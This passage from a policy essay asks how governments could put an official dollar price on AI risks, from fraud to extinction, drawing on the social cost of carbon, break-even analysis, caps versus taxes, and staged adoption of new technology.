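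Forecasts for AI could at least be shorter than those for carbon. Carbon projections run to 2300 because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. An AI model released in 2027 may be obsolete within a few years, so a forecast to 2035 might cover most of the fraud the model makes possible.

For the second module, the National Academies wanted a simple climate model that "satisfies well-defined diagnostic tests." Anyone can feed past emissions into such a model and see whether it reproduces past warming. Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophes this way, because none has happened. The nearest substitute is an uplift study, in which researchers measure how much better novices do at a task, such as hacking, when they have an AI model to help them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a risk model's estimates against such studies one step at a time. The US National Institute of Standards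 and Technology has drafted guidance on how to run them and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

Uplift studies will get more important as criminals adopt AI, because analysts will have fewer records of attacks without AI to use as a baseline. The steps of an attack aren't independent, which makes its chance of success harder to estimate. If each of three steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack would succeed 12.5 percent of the time if the steps were independent, but up to 50 percent if the same skill decides all three. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the higher figure may be closer. But a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and nobody has the data to estimate them all.

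The third module is easiest for gradual harms, since fraud losses and wages are already in dollars, but it is hard to determine which losses AI caused. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. Analysts can also model only some of the ways AI could do harm, so most totals are lower bounds, much like EPA's. For extinction, the VSL covers the deaths of people now alive but leaves out people who would have lived later.

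The discounting method looks ready to apply to AI. RFF's researchers attribute EPA's move from a 3 percent to a 2 percent discount rate partly to the fall in market interest rates since 2003, and officials could use market rates to set a discount rate for AI risk too. They would have to use the same growth forecast throughout, though. An analyst who assumes in the first module that AI will make everyone rich can't then discount as if incomes will grow at 1.5 percent.

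No government appears to have published a value for a person coming into existence. More research won't produce one, because that value depends on whether possible future people matter morally at all.

### Who could run it?

The obvious American candidate to set such a price is a small office within NIST. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff test companies' models under voluntary agreements and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That focus would suit a price for hacking, but it is a poor fit for extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in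 advance.

The mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center's staff would be in an awkward position if foreign regulators cited a damage figure the center had produced. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) lists the center's focus areas, which include AI adoption, competition with China and secure deployment, but not estimating damage.

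The center is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some observers hope this will bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear it will mute findings the industry dislikes. Either way, outsiders have to be able to check an official price for AI risk, and they couldn't do so if the center didn't publish the research behind it.

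Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has more political weight. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told AI companies to report incidents. On December 3, its chairs and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). If officials publish the incident reports and audits, they would provide the kind of data that the second module lacks.

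Recent practice isn't encouraging. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but by September it still hadn't released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his science council, which may be the closest thing to a federal estimate now under way.

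Britain is better placed to set a price. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science department, has about $80 million a year, according to ABC News. It tests models on simulated computer networks, which experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered closer to real attacks than ordinary benchmarks. The same department keeps the government's register of AI risks, and the Treasury already publishes discount rates for public projects. But the institute's job is to study and test AI models, and nobody is responsible for turning its findings into a price.

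The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from about 30 countries, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's reports. It summarizes research and doesn't recommend policies. It could supply ranges for the first two modules, as the IPCC did for climate sensitivity, and leave the pricing to governments. Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A panel on AI would face that pressure from AI companies as well.

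Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Independent auditing is currently the weakest of these steps. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims still rest on tests run by developers or by vendors the developers choose. It wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

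The social cost of carbon had a milder version of this problem. RFF helped build GIVE and then told EPA that the resulting estimates were the best available. But EPA also had outside reviewers and two other damage functions to compare with GIVE's. A government pricing AI risk would need at least as much outside review and at least as many alternatives to compare.

### Where would officials use the figure?

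The social cost of carbon mattered because agencies had to show that their rules were worth the cost. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements for AI safety, so agencies would currently have few rules in which to use an official price for AI risk.

Some jurisdictions have binding requirements. California requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires them to assess large-scale risks. New York requires safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's code of practice, which calls for risk modeling, is voluntary. Regulators can enforce the laws without a price, but they could use one to decide how strict to be.

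An official price could also be used to set taxes on AI. Faivre and Cen list several tax proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and Senator Mark Kelly's plan for a fund that technology companies would pay into. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A corrective tax would need an estimate of the damage, but a one-time tax on stock doesn't, because it raises money without rewarding a company for making its next model safer.

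Government purchasing might be the easiest place to begin. NIST's center has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI models before purchase. Suppose one model costs $40 million and analysts expect it to cause $8 million in security losses, while a rival costs $44 million and is expected to cause $2 million. The first model has the lower price, but the rival is $2 million cheaper once the expected losses are included. This approach requires no new law or tax, and the agency can later compare the forecast with the actual losses.

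### A price that moves without new evidence

Choices about whether to count harm to foreigners and how much to discount future harm took the official carbon figure from $42 to $1. A price for extinction risk would depend even more on such choices. The table gives the value of a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of extinction (p). It assumes a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for Americans and $2 million for everyone else, and that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Where later generations are counted, it also assumes that population and the value of a year of life stay constant.

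| Whose lives count | Pure time preference, δ | Price of a one-in-a-million cut in p |
|---|---|---|
| Americans now alive | Already in the VSL | $3.3 billion |
| Everyone now alive | Already in the VSL | $19 billion |
| Everyone now alive and all later generations | 1.5% | $41 billion |
| Everyone now alive and all later generations | 0.1% | $480 billion |

The last price is about 145 times the first, although every row uses the same evidence about AI. A new president could switch from the last price to the first in a day. The Super Intelligence Force could not prevent this, since it has no statutory authority either (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

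A legislature could prevent this by choosing the row itself and leaving the other modules to specialists. Congress already requires intelligence officials to report every year on threats to the country, whoever is president. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI, but the report deals mainly with the coming year and doesn't put a price on any threat. A tax might be easier to pass than a safety rule because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can enact major tax bills by a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate.

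The law would also have to say when officials must update the figure. The carbon working group left most of its assumptions unchanged for years, which would be far too slow for AI. Most experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored updating whenever the evidence changes, for example when a company releases a much more capable model or investigators document a new kind of attack. I'd also add a fixed deadline, because officials who don't want a new number could decide that nothing important has changed.

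### Getting data from the companies

Anyone can download temperature records, but AI developers hold much of the equivalent data on AI risk, such as usage logs, internal test results and records of near misses. Outside researchers usually can't examine the models themselves. A company that reports a dangerous flaw may invite a lawsuit or bad publicity, while a rival that keeps quiet looks safe.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Airlines were reluctant to share safety problems with their regulators, so NASA runs a separate reporting system. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar neutral body for AI, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, because otherwise a company could escape liability for a harm by reporting it.

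Publishing everything would be a mistake, since a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker. Officials could publish the model's structure and results, and show the detailed inputs only to auditors with security clearance. The public would then have to trust those auditors, which it doesn't have to do with the SCC.

### Would an official number mislead people?

Critics can reasonably object that an official price would make guesses look like measurements. Readers remember GIVE's $185 but not the wide range around it. Jackson and colleagues' experts warned that a more detailed risk model can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, because small changes in its assumptions greatly change its results. An estimate that is too low could be worse than none, because if it covers only a few kinds of attack, a developer can pay a small charge or pass a lenient test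 and then tell the public that the government considers its model safe.

Defenders reply that officials already put an implicit price on these risks. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. If those are equally bad, a death counts as $20 million. The large survey of AI experts described earlier used thresholds of a million deaths or $100 billion, which by the same reasoning makes a death worth $100,000. The two values differ by a factor of 200. Probably nobody intended either one, and someone would have had to notice them if a price had been published.

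Publishing an official price also lets critics challenge the assumptions behind it, as opponents of the carbon figure could do with its discount rate and damage functions. Even rough models can help a regulator choose between policies. If one model puts yearly losses from AI-assisted hacking at $200 million and another at $2 billion, but both show that better monitoring prevents more damage than stricter passwords, the regulator can prioritize monitoring.

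I think the reply succeeds for fraud, hacking and lost wages, where we will eventually be able to check estimates against actual losses. It also succeeds for the price of a one-in-a-million change in p, because that price mostly reflects choices about whose lives count, which voters should be able to see. It fails for the change in p from a particular training run. If experts' guesses run from one in a billion to one in 10,000, publishing a midpoint adds no information beyond the range, and people will quote the midpoint.

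### What a first report could publish

A responsible first report would therefore be uneven, with dollar figures for some harms and only ranges or blanks for others:

- **Fraud and hacking:** a range for yearly losses with and without AI, marked as a lower bound, and a list of the kinds of attack it leaves out.
- **Lost wages:** the average loss per displaced worker, separately for richer and poorer workers, so that readers can apply their own equity weights.
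- **Electricity and water:** local estimates instead of a national average.
- **Extinction:** the price of a one-in-a-million change in p under each choice in the table above, with published estimates of the total risk and the names of the people or groups who made them. It would give no central estimate and no charge for any particular model.

An appendix could list every important assumption, the evidence for it, and what would lead officials to change it. It should also note which decisions each figure is fit for, because thresholds for stopping a release need cautious, upper-end estimates, while lower bounds are often enough to decide which safeguard to fund first.

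Officials should write "not estimated" in every blank, and tell agencies that they may not enter zero there.

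## What can regulators use if the damage cannot be estimated?

An agency that lists the damage from extinction as "not estimated" still has to decide whether to adopt a safety rule. It can use break-even analysis to work out how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion. At the simple American price of $3.3 billion for each one-in-a-million cut in the extinction probability (p), the rule breaks even if it lowers p by:

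$10 billion / $3.3 billion ≈ 3 in a million

If AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction, the rule has to remove only about 1/3,300 of that risk to pass. Officials don't need to know whether it would remove 1/1,000 or 1/10, because it passes either way. The required reduction depends, however, on whose lives are counted.

| Basis for the price | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in p | Cut that justifies $10 billion |
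|---|---|---|
| Past US spending on asteroid defense | $250 million | 40 in a million |
| Americans now alive | $3.3 billion | 3 in a million |
| Everyone now alive | $19 billion | 0.5 in a million |
| Later generations too, with a δ of 0.1% | $480 billion | 0.02 in a million |

Shulman and Thornley similarly write that their risk estimates don't have to be accurate, since it often suffices that the risks "exceed some low value." They use published estimates to put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85 percent over a decade. At their lowest valuation, their $400 billion package would break even if it removed about 3 percent of that risk.

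US guidance allows break-even analysis. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends it when benefits that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The White House budget office reinstated that version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

But a new federal rule must now do more than break even. Under the Trump administration's "one-in, ten-out" policy, significant new rules also require substantially larger offsets, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) explains. An agency with an AI rule that costs $10 billion would have to find savings elsewhere even if everyone agreed the rule was worth it.

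The method's main weakness is that someone still has to judge whether a rule would reduce the probability of disaster enough to justify its cost, and nobody can tell a reduction of 3 in a million from one of 0.3 in a million. A rule that costs $1 million needs a reduction of only 1 in 3.3 billion, so supporters can use the method to defend almost any paperwork requirement. A rule might also raise the probability of disaster, for example by slowing a careful company while a careless rival catches up. Officials should therefore have to explain how a rule would prevent a disaster and compare it with cheaper rules that might do the same.

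### Starting from a target

Some governments avoid estimating the damage from carbon by first choosing how far to cut emissions. Suppose a country has to cut 30 million tons a year. Insulation can save 10 million tons at £40 a ton, wind farms another 15 million at £90, and heat pumps 10 million more at £200. The country needs all of the insulation and wind farms and half of the heat pumps, so its carbon value is £200 a ton. Any project that saves a ton for less is worth doing. The list of measures, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, is called a marginal abatement cost curve.

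The British government replaced its damage-based values with this approach in 2009. It kept the approach because it relies less on uncertain estimates of damage and fits the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, according to the UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021). Officials took £326, the median carbon price for 2040 in models used by the IPCC, and assumed the value rises by 1.5 percent a year. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) lists the current figures as £273 a ton for 2025 and £398 for 2050, in 2022 prices. A rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions in 2025 is therefore worth £2.73 billion.

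Abatement costs are uncertain too. British officials set a range of 50 percent above and below their values, but the government's own model produced an estimate of £576 for 2040, which is outside that range.

Stern and Stiglitz (2021) recommend a similar method for the United States in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*. They argue that the standard models can't handle dangers whose probabilities nobody can define, and that those models have led some economists to accept about 4°C of warming. Governments, by contrast, had agreed to keep warming well below 2°C. If the models captured everything, a price based on damage should roughly match a price based on a sensible target, but the damage-based price has been much lower.

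*A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2022) estimates the carbon price needed to meet a climate target from several kinds of evidence, including the prices at which clean technologies become cheaper than fossil fuels. A commission led by Stern and Stiglitz had earlier estimated that the price would need to be $50 to $100 a ton by 2030. Governments have since adopted stricter targets, so the paper treats $100 as a minimum.

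In *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) choose a year for reaching net zero, draw an emissions path to it, and use a model of the US economy to find the carbon price that keeps emissions on that path in the near term. They estimate prices only about ten years ahead because nobody knows what removing the last tons will cost. They assume that other policies, such as efficiency standards, also cut emissions, and they would repeat the exercise regularly. For 2025, they get a price of $32 a ton if the country aims for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040.

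These three prices also show a flaw in the method. Moving the target forward by 20 years nearly triples the price, and the choice of year depends on how much people today should give up for later generations. The dispute over the discount rate is about the same question, but a target has no explicit δ for critics to check. Reviewing the British method in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (Helm 2009), the Oxford economist Dieter Helm accepts a target-based value for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but says the social cost of carbon matters to anyone who cares about efficiency. A value calculated from a target can't be used to judge whether the target is worth meeting.

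Stern and colleagues reply that whoever set the target has already compared costs and benefits, explicitly or implicitly. This is a fairly good reply when a legislature has voted on the target, as Britain's did, because voters can at least hold someone responsible for the judgment. But that doesn't show the judgment was right. Stern and colleagues also acknowledge doubts about whether a price based on a target meets the requirement in American law to count a rule's benefits.

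A single price can also fail to encourage the steps that a distant target requires. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, notes that about two-thirds of the emission cuts in US electricity from 2005 to 2019 came from replacing coal with gas. That switch was cheap, but it left the country with gas plants that will keep emitting for years. Early spending on solar panels and batteries looked expensive per ton of emissions avoided, but it did more to make deep cuts possible later.

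### What would an AI target be?

A government could aim to keep p below 0.1 percent this century, but nobody could tell whether it was succeeding, whereas Britain can count its emissions every year.

A target-based price would also need an abatement cost curve. Companies know what they spend on testing and monitoring, but not how much each measure lowers the risk. No one has real numbers for this curve, but Jones's formula for safety spending has the right shape and shows how the method would work. If the target were to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, his baseline inputs would put the price at about $17 billion, the cost of the last one-in-a-million reduction needed to reach it. If spending were 20 times as effective, which is roughly what Shulman and Thornley's guess implies, the price would be about $0.8 billion. No amount of spending could meet a target below 0.5 percent,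 because Jones assumes that spending can remove only half of the risk.

Jones chose those inputs for illustration. No known cost curve leads to a target for p, so regulators who can't estimate the damage would also lack the target this method requires.

A regulator could instead set a target for something measurable, such as the share of break-in attempts that a company's monitoring catches in tests. The costs of reaching a 99 percent target would then be actual costs. But a company can meet such a target without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance if the tests are similar to one another but real attacks vary.

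Targets are more useful for some gradual harms, such as discrimination, than for others, such as fraud. They add little for fraud because the losses are already in dollars, which a regulator can use directly. For discrimination, officials could limit how often hiring software unfairly rejects applicants, then find the cheapest way to stay within that limit, without pricing each rejection.

### When a cap beats a tax

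The other option is to limit the dangerous activity. In a 1974 paper, long before his work on climate catastrophes, Weitzman worked out when this is better than a tax.

On a graph with the amount of the activity along the bottom and dollars per unit up the side, one line slopes down and shows what one more unit is worth to companies. Another slopes up and shows the damage from one more unit. The best amount is where the lines cross. A regulator who knew both lines could set a tax at the height of the crossing, or a cap at the amount directly below it, and get the same result.

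Suppose the regulator expects the lines to cross at 100 units and $100 million per unit, but each unit turns out to be worth $30 million more to companies than expected. Companies then expand under the tax until the next unit is worth only $100 million to them, but stay at 100 units under the cap. The table assumes that each additional unit is worth $1 million less to companies than the one before.

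| | Marginal damage rises by $0.5 million per unit | Marginal damage rises by $5 million per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, in hindsight | 120 units | 105 units |
| Amount under the tax | 130 units | 130 units |
| Amount under the cap | 100 units | 100 units |
| Loss from using the tax | $75 million | $1,875 million |
| Loss from using the cap | $300 million | $75 million |

Weitzman's general result for straight lines is:

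average advantage of the tax = σ² · (k − d) / (2k²)

Here k is how fast the value of a unit falls, d is how fast marginal damage rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value. The cap does better than the tax when d is larger than k. Mistakes about the height of the damage line don't affect this comparison, as long as they are unrelated to what the activity is worth, because companies respond to the tax or the cap, not the damage.

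For carbon, this result favors a tax. One year's emissions add little to a stock of gas that has built up over more than a century, so the damage from a ton is nearly the same whether the world emits slightly more or slightly less that year. Stern and Stiglitz argue that quantity limits may still be better in some cases, because carbon emissions are not the only market failure.

An AI threshold could make the damage line extremely steep. If experts can place the threshold between 900 and 910 units of activity, each unit in that range adds an average of 10 percentage points to the probability of crossing it. A tax might fail to stop companies before 900 units if new models are more profitable than the regulator expected. A cap at 850 units would stop them regardless of profits, if the regulator can enforce it.

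But if the threshold could be anywhere, every unit adds the same small risk and the damage line is flat, so Weitzman's result favors a tax. The argument for a cap therefore requires some idea of where the danger begins.

A cap, like a tax, must be set in some unit. If that unit is computing power, better algorithms would weaken either policy, and officials would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

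Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for computation, which would let efficient companies sell what they don't use. They aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, and their design would need changes to deal with extinction. If the danger comes from a single very capable model, a company could buy enough permits to train it while the industry stayed under the cap, so the limit would have to apply to each model. Giving out free permits in the usual way would also be a problem, because companies that produce more receive more permits.

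### Slowing down to learn

A limit can also be temporary. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each industry chooses between an old technology and the new one. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is dangerous, some industries can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

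In the paper's example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. After ten years without a disaster, the 20 percent chance falls to about 13 percent. The table shows the best pace of adoption, with the first row calculated from the paper's formula.

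| | New technology adds 0.6 points to growth | New technology adds 1.8 points to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Least harmful industries adopt after | 18 years | 9 years |
| All industries have adopted after | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

Surprisingly, a better technology should take longer to spread everywhere. Damage grows with the technology's power, so being unable to abandon it does more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices less.

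The result depends on several conditions:

- Some industries can't go back.
- Damage rises in proportion to the technology's capability and exceeds what the technology produces. If damage is smaller than that, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although still gradually.
- People learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology.
- Society is neutral toward risk, and the discount rate is higher than the growth rate.

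The condition about learning is the most doubtful for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, which is plausible for fraud. But if a danger appears only when millions of people rely on AI, regulators will learn little by waiting, and a trial in a few industries would be more useful. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments for later work. They also measure damage in lost output and assume that people survive it and can change course, so their 40 to 60 years is not an estimate of how long to delay a technology that might kill everyone.

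In the model, companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but the rate would have to differ between industries. In the paper's illustration, where companies in the most harmful industry bear a little under half of the damage, their tax would start at about 99 percent of what they produce with the technology, which is close to a ban. A single rate for all industries can't change which ones adopt first, and the most harmful industries may be the most eager to adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages a democracy.

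Acemoglu and Lensman propose an alternative they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries with low potential for harm may use the technology freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. Officials need only a rough ranking of industries by harm and a date, which is much less information than they need for the tax. But the sandbox controls only who uses AI, so it doesn't address a model that is dangerous while its developer is still training it.

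### Which tool needs to know least?

Break-even analysis requires the least knowledge of p, since officials make only one yes-or-no judgment about each rule. To set a cap, they also have to say roughly where the danger begins, and to set a target-based price, they need to know what p would be at every level of spending. But break-even analysis works only on a rule that somebody has already designed, so it can't supply a tax rate or the level of a cap.

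Regulators can still use it to test a cap. Suppose a cap on training delays new AI products at a cost of $10 billion. At the American price, the cap has to lower p by at least 3 in a million to justify that cost. If companies in other countries would train the same models during the delay, the cap might not lower p that much. An agreement that also bound those companies could pass the test easily, even if it cost several times as much.
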